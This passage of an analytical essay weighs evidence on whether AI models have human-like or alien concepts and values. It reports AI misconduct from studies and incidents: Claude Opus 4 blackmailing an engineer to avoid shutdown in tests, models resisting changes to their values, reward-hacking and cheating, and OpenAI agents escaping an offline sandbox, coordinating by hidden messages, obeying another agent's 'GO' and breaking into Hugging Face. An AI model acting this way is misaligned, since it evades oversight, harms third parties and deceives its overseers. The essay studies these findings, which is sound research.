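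Researchers have described even this small piece of arithmetic in more than one way. Lindsey and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found that some language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by rotation. A clock face with ten marks, 36 degrees apart, shows how rotation gives the last digit. The digit 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, and the mark at 180 degrees is 5. Nikankin and colleagues instead described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". These accounts may describe different models, or the same process at different levels of detail.

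### How much the methods explain

Lindsey's team got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Even in those cases, they write, they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The researchers can't interpret the difference between the approximate copy and the original model. The copy also leaves out how the model selects which earlier tokens to use, which mattered in the French version of the "opposite of small" prompt. The Jacobian lens's output is mostly noise in about the first third of the network.

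These gaps matter most when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a harmful hidden aim, and an inspection would detect such an aim a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. If the inspection finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 7.7%. The numbers are invented, but Lindsey and colleagues likewise say that if their methods found no problems, this would be only modest evidence of safety.

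The tools are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) described a new version of the Jacobian lens that sorts activations into groups, calculates a separate average for each, and largely ignores the groups that give poor results. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

Two of the leading teams have nevertheless moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Smith and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had historically aimed at "fully understanding the mechanisms of neural network models", but that its priorities had "shifted substantially" over the past year towards work likely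 to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team now concentrates on detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down and on finding the causes of bad behaviour, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize.

Lindsey doesn't say that full understanding is impossible. One reason for the change is that developers need to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets. Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes reading the chain of thought less useful and inspecting activations more urgent. Still, a team that expected to explain whole networks soon would have less reason to look for quicker results.

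### Effort, size or principle

Some of what remains obscure could clearly be understood with more work. The Othello board became easy to read once researchers looked for the right quantity. Lindsey and colleagues report that, when their method works, a trained person can usually get the overall picture from one of their diagrams in an hour or two. At that rate, a full-time researcher could study between one and two thousand prompts a year, so a great deal remains unexamined. AI systems could do much of this work faster.

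Size is a bigger obstacle. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and examining each pair for one second would take about 14 million years. Most of those pairs presumably don't matter, but the researchers' most consistent finding was that the mechanisms were very complicated, even for simple prompts. They think a faithful description of the model would need an "overwhelmingly large causal graph".

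People understand systems that are too big to take in at once, such as a national power grid, by finding simpler descriptions that are accurate enough for a purpose. If a network is largely a collection of heuristics, as Vafa and colleagues suspect, there may be no short description of the whole. Researchers might still be able to understand parts of it, just as people can look up an entry in an encyclopedia, which has no short description either. To decide whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising a test, researchers need to understand the parts involved in that behaviour, but not unrelated parts such as those it uses to add numbers.

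None of these studies shows that any part of a network's computation is inscrutable in principle, but they can't rule it out either, because their methods are much better at finding concepts that people can name than ones they can't. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that the 30 million features fail to reproduce could consist of ordinary concepts that the method missed, or of concepts with no human counterpart. The first explanation would become more likely if better methods kept shrinking that part and people could understand the newly found features. The second would become more likely if that part stopped shrinking, or if researchers found features that reliably controlled behaviour but that nobody could label.

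Lindsey and colleagues describe AI as a new kind of intelligence, like ours in some ways but "entirely alien in others". This is closer to Pachocki's view than one might expect from Anthropic, the main proponent of the human-derived view. The description is compatible with the human-derived view because the persona selection account is only about the Assistant.

Pachocki expects that understanding these systems may require help from more powerful AI, which raises the problem of whether to trust an AI's explanation of another AI, or of itself. Claude's account of how it does addition is a reason not to take such explanations at face value. Researchers can instead test a claim about a feature by intervening on that feature.

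## Comparisons with human brains, judgments and errors

Researchers can intervene on a feature to test one claim at a time, but they have to find the feature first. They can also compare how a whole model organizes its concepts with how people organize theirs, without labelling any features. If scale makes a model's concepts more alien, larger models should organize their concepts less like people do.

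### Comparing patterns of distances

Researchers can compare a model's activations with a brain's signals even though the two have different units and nobody knows which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. They show both systems the same items and measure how much each system's responses to any two items differ. If items that produce similar responses in one system usually do so in the other, the two organize the items in a similar way. Neuroscientists call this method representational similarity analysis.

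Suppose a person rates how different a dog, a wolf and a car are on a scale from 0 to 10, and two tiny models represent each concept with two numbers. Model A puts the dog at (0, 0), the wolf at (3, 0) and the car at (0, 4). Model B puts the dog at (0, 0), the car at (3, 0) and the wolf at (3, 4). The distances are:

| Pair | Person | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 2 | 3 | 5 |
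| Dog and car | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Wolf and car | 10 | 5 | 4 |

To correlate two columns, we subtract each column's average from its entries. The person's ratings become −5, 2 and 3, and model A's distances become −1, 0 and 1. We multiply the matching entries and add the products, which gives 8. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two columns' sums of squares gives 8/√(38 × 2), or about 0.92. The same calculation gives −0.80 for model B, which may have put the dog near the car because both words have three letters. Doubling or rotating all of model A's coordinates wouldn't change its correlation with the person's ratings. Three distances are too few for a real study, because unrelated systems would often match by chance, but 128 concepts give 8,128 distances.

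Another measure compares only nearest neighbours. For the person, the dog's nearest neighbour is the wolf, the wolf's is the dog, and the car's is the dog. Model A matches all three, so it scores 1, even though it represents a dog and a car as far more alike than the person does. Model B matches only the car's nearest neighbour and scores one third. Much of the dispute about whether models are converging depends on which of these measures researchers use.

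### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as neural networks improve, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, whether they learn from text, pictures or sound. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision models and the captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they counted how many of the ten nearest neighbours the two models shared. Stronger language models agreed more with the vision models, although they had learned only from text.

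If the hypothesis is true, it counts against the idea that capable AI will have alien concepts, because human brains also model reality. But models that converged on an accurate picture of the world would share our concepts only as far as our own picture is accurate.

The agreement was also modest. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with one vision model and one language model. With 1,024 pictures to choose from, the two models shared 13.5% of their neighbours, compared with about 1% by chance. With 15 million, they shared only 0.8%. In a small collection, both models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because there is only one other car. In a large one, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make. Pairs of models of the same kind kept agreeing as the collection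 grew. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but organize the details differently. They also found that agreement improved with stronger language models but levelled off for recent ones.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures still showed similarity after the captions were shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures, especially for models with more activations per layer. Researchers also tend to report the best match between any two layers, which favours deep models. A model with 30 layers and one with 24 give 720 pairs to choose from. After they corrected for both effects, the correlation between a language model's ability and its score on a measure that uses all the distances fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on shared neighbours, the correlation stayed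 near 0.85. They therefore propose that models converge on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart things are.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that both criticisms depend partly on technical choices. Ten neighbours out of 15 million is a much stricter test than ten out of 1,024, and agreement is closer to stable if the number of neighbours grows with the collection. The correction for choosing the best layers can also remove a real trend. When they fixed the layer in advance, the measure that uses all the distances still rose with language model size. They leave open whether models converge on more than which items are neighbours.

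Two papers from November 2026 show how much the captions matter. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* found that newer language models do continue the trend if the captions are clean and informative, but that vision and language models still agree much less than two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* corrected for inconsistencies in how language models represent different captions of the same scene. This changed the ranking of the models and the interpretation of the trend with scale.

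The evidence for shared broad categories still holds, but the evidence for a single shared model of reality is weak. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that even strong convergence among models wouldn't show that they had converged on reality. Models could agree because they learned the same errors, as students might from a faulty textbook.

### Recordings from human brains

The largest comparison with brains, *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers 630 models with between 1.33 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers used brain scans of people looking at thousands of photographs. They gave the photographs to 594 vision models and written descriptions of them to 36 language models, then compared the patterns of similarity in the models with those in the scans. Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks tended to be more like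 the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models.

In the models that Shen and colleagues followed through training, similarity to the brain rose before performance did, and they suggest this similarity may be a necessary step towards higher ability. The order is weak evidence for that, since one change can come before another without being necessary for it. A bigger problem is that the study used a measure that Gröger and colleagues found to be inflated in larger networks, and did not apply their correction. Better language models are usually larger, so some of the 0.89 may come from size alone.

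Most studies of language and the brain instead use a kind of probe that predicts brain activity from a model's activations. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-scan studies, 22 of which did this. Several found that larger models predict brain activity better. But a larger model also produces more activations per word, and a formula with more inputs can fit the data better regardless of what those inputs represent. When one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another team found that models trained on only 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, predicted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions.

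López-Cardona and colleagues read the 25 studies as support for the Platonic hypothesis. I put more weight on the last two results, which suggest that models become brain-like early and that further scale adds little to the resemblance. This is some evidence against the idea that scaling makes models steadily more human, but it is not evidence that scaling makes them alien.

### Judgments about objects and words

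People and models can also take the same test. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open models questions about 128 objects, such as whether a lion is more like a banjo or a car. They used each model's 35,000 answers to build a map that put similar objects close together, and compared it with a map based on 4.7 million judgments by 12,340 people.

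Larger models matched people better, with a correlation of 0.45 between the number of parameters and the match. But larger models also tend to differ in other ways, such as the length of text they can handle. When all these differences were considered together, the total number of parameters had no significant effect, although the width of some parts of the network did. The best predictor of the match was instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions.

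Pachocki worries that further training will wear away what models inherit from human text, and instruction tuning seems to do the opposite. However, instruction tuning relies heavily on examples and preferences from people, whereas Pachocki is concerned about reinforcement learning on very hard problems. In the few model families where Studdiford and colleagues could compare the stages of post-training, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers had much less effect on how closely models matched people than the earlier stages did. They also found that some open models matched people better than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, despite much lower benchmark scores. One strong model can't establish a trend, so the comparison should be repeated with newer models.

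*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) examines where models and people differ. Twenty people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 Mandarin words on ten dimensions of meaning, such as how strongly a word relates to space, movement or social life. Later models agreed better with people on every dimension except emotion and animacy, which is roughly how far a word suggests a living thing.

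A flat trend could just mean that the first model already agreed with people as well as the last. The researchers' brain recordings make this less likely, at least for emotion. They recorded the brain activity of a speaker telling eight stories and of 22 listeners, then used each set of ratings to predict the listeners' activity from the speaker's. Taken together, the models' ratings predicted it about as well as the human ratings did. But the models' predictions overlapped least with those from human ratings on emotion. With later models, the overlap grew for animacy but not for emotion or causality.

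Hong and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, since a model trained on text has never had a racing heart or a quarrel. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their use of "larger" is also imprecise, because OpenAI hasn't published the models' sizes and the researchers ranked all five using outside estimates. Studdiford and colleagues found something similar using a different method. Their models matched people less well on animals and food than on furniture and containers.

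### Reading times

People read a word more slowly when they don't expect it. A word's surprisal, the same −ln *p* that pretraining minimizes, measures how unexpected the word is to a language model. To test how closely a model's expectations match a reader's, researchers first predict reading times from simple facts such as each word's length and frequency, then measure how much adding surprisal improves the prediction (*Beyond Static and Linear*, 2026).

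At first, better language models also gave better predictions of reading times. In 2023, Oh and Schuler reported that among transformers, the type of model now used for language, larger ones predict reading times less well. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) summarizes the explanations since then. The main one is that large models are too good at predicting rare words. Suppose an article about a river mentions an osprey. A typical reader might give "osprey" a probability of 0.001, for a surprisal of 6.9, while a large model trained on many bird guides gives it 0.1, for a surprisal of 2.3. The reader then slows down more than the model's surprisal predicts. Larger models also underestimate how long people spend on names and overestimate how long they spend on small grammatical words.

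*Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extended the result to brain scans. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found that reading times are predicted best by models that behave like n-gram models, which use only the statistics of short runs of words. On this measure, people are closer than chatbots to the simple statistical predictors that sceptics take chatbots to be.

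This is the clearest case in which scale makes models less like people, but the difference looks more like extra knowledge than alien concepts. An ornithologist would expect the osprey too, without having an alien mind. The mismatch also may not extend through the whole network. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites a finding that activations in a model's early layers are better than surprisal at predicting how long people first look at a word. It also cites a warning that untrained networks of the same size can reproduce much of the fit of such predictors, which is also a problem in the brain studies.

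### Errors on easy questions

In November 2026, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al.) tested 18 recent models on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong and at least three of four people had solved it.

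The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test required 16 correct answers in a row, four for each of a question's four versions. The five models averaged 86% on this test, from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got 93.4% on a single try but only 73.7% on the stricter test.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries. If its errors were random, it would have about a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in all 16 of 16 tries. It did much better than that because its errors fall mostly on a few questions that it gets wrong nearly every time. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of four variants of a spatial reasoning question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they rarely failed the other three.

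About 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving a picture, most often by misjudging a position or direction, or by miscounting. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Longer reasoning doesn't help much with misperception. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its score on the 16-answer test rose from 55% to 97.5% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision.

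A single person got about 91% of the original questions right, even though the researchers had removed the ones that people found hardest. The best models are more accurate than a typical person here, but they do worst on different kinds of question. On the 315 candidate questions, people scored lowest in mathematics and symbol manipulation (76%) and highest in vision (84%). On the final originals, the models scored highest in mathematics (98%) and lowest in vision (83%). Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

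That negative correlation probably overstates the difference between models and people. The writers needed questions that at least one model would get wrong. Models rarely fail at logical deduction, so the writers may have had to make those questions unusually tricky, which would make them harder for people too. In vision, a plain question about overlapping keys would be enough to make a model fail. A fairer comparison would start with questions chosen without regard to how hard models find them.

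Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues gave 25 people and eight models sequences that followed hidden patterns such as ABCDDCBA (*Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, 2025). The same pattern was hardest for people and models. But a model's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how closely its difficulties matched people's. Llama-3.3-70B was among the most accurate models, yet its accuracy across the eight patterns correlated with people's at only 0.42. Phi-4 got just 32% of the answers right, but its correlation was 0.78. These correlations are rough because they are based on only eight patterns.

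Many of the errors in Humanity's First Exam are ordinary. In 40% of the cases that Kelly and colleagues examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Some models gave the textbook answer to a famous riddle without noticing that the question had changed. People do this too. When a question asked about an event that never happened, three of the four people named a real treaty. Newer models also make fewer of these errors. Claude Fable 5.1 got 86% on a single try, compared with 93% for Fable 5.2. We'd expect this if the cause is poor eyesight rather than alien concepts, though the questions that nearly every model fails need a closer look.

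### From concepts to values

None of these measures can distinguish a kind mind from a cruel one. Suppose one agent gives helping a stranger a value of 2, ignoring the stranger 0 and hurting the stranger −2, and another agent gives them −2, 0 and 2. The differences between the three outcomes are 2, 2 and 4 for both agents, so the two sets of differences have a correlation of exactly 1, even though the agents want opposite things.

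Similarity between a model's concepts and ours does support Carlsmith's argument about building motives from concepts the model already has. An instruction to avoid harm is more likely to generalize as we intend if the model's concept of harm covers the same cases as ours.

Differences in concepts could cause trouble even in a well-meaning model. Its concept of animacy affects what it would protect under a rule against hurting anyone, and its concept of emotion affects what it would count as hurt. If models' understanding of these concepts really is less humanlike, and later models don't close the gap, developers can't count on scale to fix it. But most of the evidence comes from models more than a year old rating single words. To find out whether the gap matters, researchers would have to study what models do when someone could get hurt.

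## Tests and incidents that bear on models' values

We can predict how a model will treat people from its values only if those values stay roughly the same across situations. The text-predictor view implies that they won't. The other two views allow for stable values but differ on whether those values would be like ours.

### Five hundred outcomes, two at a time

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models for stable preferences. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two descriptions at a time and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They repeated each question many times, in both orders, to estimate how likely the model was to prefer one outcome to the other.

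They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain these choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a variance *σ*²(*x*), which allows for some inconsistency, and

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If two averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the better outcome 84% of the time. Preferences count as coherent if one set of utilities also predicts choices that the researchers left out when they fitted it.

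Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had more coherent preferences. They were less often indifferent and rarely preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. Random answers would produce such a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

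These results count against the text-predictor view, but coherent answers don't have to express the network's own values. An actor who knows Scrooge well could answer 500 questions as Scrooge without contradicting himself.

Some of the preferences resembled people's. GPT-4o, for example, discounted future money steeply over the first months and more gently after that, as people tend to. More capable models had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping pretraining data. Most of them preferred not to gain power by force. The more capable models also had a stronger preference against having their values changed.

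The researchers also tested how models value human lives. For each country, they fitted the utility of saving *N* lives with the formula *U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*. The fitted curves imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, the model may deny preferring one country's people to another's.

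The ten-to-one figure is less solid than it sounds. One Japanese life is worth *N* American lives when

*N* = *e* to the power (*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵤ)/*a*ᵤ,

where *j* stands for Japan and *u* for the United States. A rate of ten needs an exponent of 2.3, and halving the exponent brings the rate down to about three. A modest shift in the model's answers can therefore move the headline number a long way.

### Changing the question

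In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values models seemed to hold depended heavily on the format of the question. They also repeated the comparison of lives with an option to treat the two groups as equal, and GPT-4o usually chose it. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) had reported the same problem with a popular political quiz. Models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose from the list, and also when the prompt was slightly reworded.

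Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with people in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*. Most of the models leaned towards answering "no" to a moral dilemma, even when the question was reworded so that "no" meant the opposite choice. Such a model might advise against reporting a colleague if one user asks whether to report them, and against keeping quiet if another asks whether to keep quiet. The people in the study didn't have this bias. Comparisons of models with and without chatbot training suggested that this training had caused the bias.

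A preference for the word "no" is hardly a moral position, though wording affects people's answers too. This preference is good evidence for the text-predictor view and a small example of post-training making a model less like a person.

*Utility Engineering* asks each question in both orders and averages the answers, which would hide a bias of this sort. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, so it would look indifferent. A model that chose *x* over *y* 95% of the time in one order and 45% in the other would average 70%. That average might be quite stable, but a user gets the question in only one order.

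It is better to infer a model's preference from its behavior than to ask for it. In the coin-flip experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude consistently predicted the result that would have it solve a dice problem rather than help to poison a city. That is only one preference in one model, but it is hard to explain if models have no stable preferences. It also doesn't support the view that AI minds are alien, since most people would share this preference.

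### From insecure code to hostility

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply whose code contained a security hole. The users hadn't asked for the holes, and the replies didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions selected to show the effect, it gave hostile or malicious answers about 20% of the time, and some of these recommended that AI enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed beforehand, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

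*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the open Qwen models. It didn't appear when the training replies contained secure code, or insecure code for educational purposes. Since insecure code alone wasn't enough, the model seems to have responded to what the code implied about the person who wrote it. Someone who secretly leaves a security flaw in a customer's software is likely to be unpleasant in other ways.

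OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o, which it called a "misaligned persona" feature, that controls this behaviour. In ordinary text, the feature was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the model's answers more malicious, and suppressing it made them less so. A further 120 examples of good behaviour brought the misaligned answers back to zero.

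### The character that training implies

The persona selection account explains this result well, because it treats every later training example as evidence about which of the network's cast of characters the Assistant is. If *c* is a character and *y* is a reply in the training data, then

P(*c* | *y*) ∝ P(*c*) × P(*y* | *c*).

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 98% chance of being helpful, a 1.9% chance of being careless and a 0.1% chance of being malicious. Suppose also that the helpful character puts a security hole in its code 1% of the time, the careless one 20% of the time and the malicious one 80% of the time. One insecure reply raises the probability of the malicious character to about 6%, and five raise it to 98%. If the user has asked for insecure code for a class, all three characters would supply it, so the reply is no evidence of which one wrote it.

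Training doesn't follow this formula exactly. GPT-4o still answered most questions normally after thousands of bad examples, so the account predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

Anthropic found a similar effect when it trained Claude to cheat on programming tasks, after which the model also expressed a desire for world domination. Anthropic fixed this by explicitly asking for the cheating during training, so that cheating no longer implied anything bad about the Assistant. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child learning to bully and learning to play a bully in a school play.

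Emergent misalignment supports the human-derived view, because the model made a connection that people would make. A network with alien concepts might have connected the insecure code to something else, such as its line lengths. A defender of the text-predictor view could reply that insecure code and nasty opinions appear on the same internet forums, so the model has only learned which kinds of text go together. That would also explain why the educational examples were harmless. But this explanation isn't very different from the persona account, since "the sort of person who posts on that forum" is a persona.

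The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, that narrow training wears away a model's earlier safety training. If any narrow training did this, training on secure code should have had some effect too. The effect would therefore have to depend on what the examples contain, which would leave unexplained why insecure code causes it and secure code does not.

None of this is very comforting, because human writing contains many villains. The experiments also used only small amounts of extra training. A commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues asked about the much larger amounts of reinforcement learning that developers now use. The commenter noted that in *AI 2027*, this training gradually distorts the model's existing persona rather than replacing it with another from the pretraining data. A distorted persona might not resemble anyone in that data.

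### Traits that pass through numbers

Subliminal learning is harder to fit into the human-derived view. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a student model, another copy of the original, on those numbers. In one case, the student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) gives an example with cats, in which the student answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after training on sequences like "845, 778, 982".

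A student model can pick up a love of cats from lists of numbers generated by a teacher model with that trait, which a person could not do. Students also became hostile when trained on numbers from a teacher that had been through the insecure-code training, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

The main condition is that the teacher and student start from the same or very nearly the same parameters. The effect mostly disappeared when they came from different base models, so the numbers can't be a code that any sufficiently clever reader could decipher.

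A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's parameters by a small amount *t*. Let *J* be the table of derivatives that gives the change in the network's outputs, on some input, for a small change in each parameter. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the original model's by about *Jt*. If the student takes one small training step of size *η* towards the teacher's outputs, its parameters move by about

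*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* *t*.

To find out whether this is in the teacher's direction, we multiply the two movements together:

*s* · *t* = *η* |*Jt*|².

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Even training on a list of numbers will usually move it slightly towards everything the teacher has learned. If the student had started from different parameters, its *J* would be different and the result wouldn't hold.

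Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem along these lines and illustrated it with a small image network. They trained a student network on images of random noise to match some of its teacher's outputs other than the digit labels. The training included no handwritten digits or digit labels, yet the student correctly identified more than half of the digits in a standard test.

The calculation assumes a single tiny training step and access to the teacher's exact outputs. A language model that trains on text sees only a sample of those outputs and takes many steps, so the trait may not transfer. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one Qwen model. Others found it in a small Gemma model. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set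 of added parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' versions of its models. If the paper is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters have less reason to worry. The image network shows that the basic mechanism doesn't need LoRA, though that network is very different from a chatbot.

Subliminal learning supports the alien-mind view of how models learn, because people have no comparable way of acquiring a trait. The traits were ordinary, so the result is not evidence of alien values. A sceptic can also fairly describe the effect as statistics. But it weakens the assumption that people can tell what a model will learn by reading its training data, at least when another copy of the same model wrote that data.

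### Teaching values on purpose

Developers have had mixed results trying to give models good values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) started from tests in which models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did this up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Teaching Claude why*. *How Anthropic aligns its models* reports that the behaviour came from the pretrained model, not from badly designed rewards. The usual chatbot training didn't cover agents that use tools, so it hadn't corrected the behaviour.

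Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What* reports that training the model on good responses to dilemmas like those in the test cut the blackmail rate in one experiment only from 22% to 15%. When the same responses also included the ethical reasoning behind them, the rate fell to 3%. Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own worked about as well, even though this didn't resemble the test. It took 3 million tokens of text, compared with 85 million tokens of test-like examples for the same improvement.

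Kutasov and colleagues found that the test-like examples improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. Documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well helped more broadly. Anthropic says no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in these tests.

The persona selection account would predict the result of the advice experiment. If the Assistant gives thoughtful advice about other people's dilemmas, it is probably a character that would behave decently in its own. This inference isn't certain, since people often give better advice than they follow, and a perfect score on a well-known test might partly mean that the model recognises the test. Still, if the model had only learned which words to avoid in a particular scenario, it would be difficult to explain why training it on advice changed its actions.

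In December 2026, however, Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Pachocki fears this, and the statement carries extra weight because it comes from Anthropic, which has done the most to promote the persona selection account.

Persona selection may explain why a few thousand lines of bad code can spoil a model's whole character, when a great deal of good training improves it only in places. A security hole is strong evidence of bad character because a decent programmer would rarely leave one on purpose. Politely declining to build a bomb is only weak evidence of good character, since a schemer who wanted to keep users' trust would decline too. Most good deeds are similarly weak evidence because good and bad characters are almost equally likely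 to do them. Explaining the reasons for an action may work better because the explanation rules out more of the bad characters.

Generalization is patchy in people too. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, and found that a child's honesty in one situation poorly predicted the same child's honesty in another. Lindsey's statement favours the view that AI minds are alien only if models generalize less consistently than people, or are inconsistent in stranger ways.

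### What the agents did at Hugging Face

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models acted on some of the values OpenAI had taught them but not on others. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well several models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they found a way to leave messages for one another, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to their test.

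The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. By then, most of the agents had already worked out the right answer from the test's public code. They carried on because they thought the grader would also check how they had got it. The grader didn't check this, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

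OpenAI traces the behaviour to training. Reinforcement learning had rewarded increasing amounts of cheating in one of the training runs for the main model responsible. The habit of leaving messages probably came from exercises that allowed agents to work together. The agents also seldom gave up on impossible tasks, and they adopted goals from one another too readily. One agent stopped because it judged that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but it went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

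The agents' individual acts are easy to recognise, because people also cheat in exams and follow orders against their better judgment. The boundaries the agents kept are odder. When one agent suggested politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. Pachocki cites the agents' refusal to do this to humans as a boundary that held. But it is strange to break in while refusing on principle to ask for access. The agents seem to have learned a specific rule against manipulating people but not the reason for it, which would also have ruled out the break-in.

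Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and left. Others took drastic steps to stop the transfer of private data. A crowd of people with different upbringings would also split like this, but most of these agents were copies of one model. Each copy's behavior seems to have depended a good deal on what it had just read.

OpenAI later measured how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during the same test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This fits the persona selection account if those instructions bring out the Assistant, but it fits the alien-mind view equally well, since that view predicts good conduct in familiar surroundings and trouble elsewhere. The incident is therefore strong evidence that the taught values were brittle, but much weaker evidence about whether something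 alien lay behind them.

The text-predictor view explains this behavior poorly, because agents that divide up work and pursue an aim for days are doing more than producing plausible text, even if nobody is willing to call the aim a value. Pachocki also writes that an unnamed model from another company had probably twisted its decent-sounding reasoning to reach a goal. One of OpenAI's agents did something similar when it noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and then returned to the goal.

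### How often agents cheat

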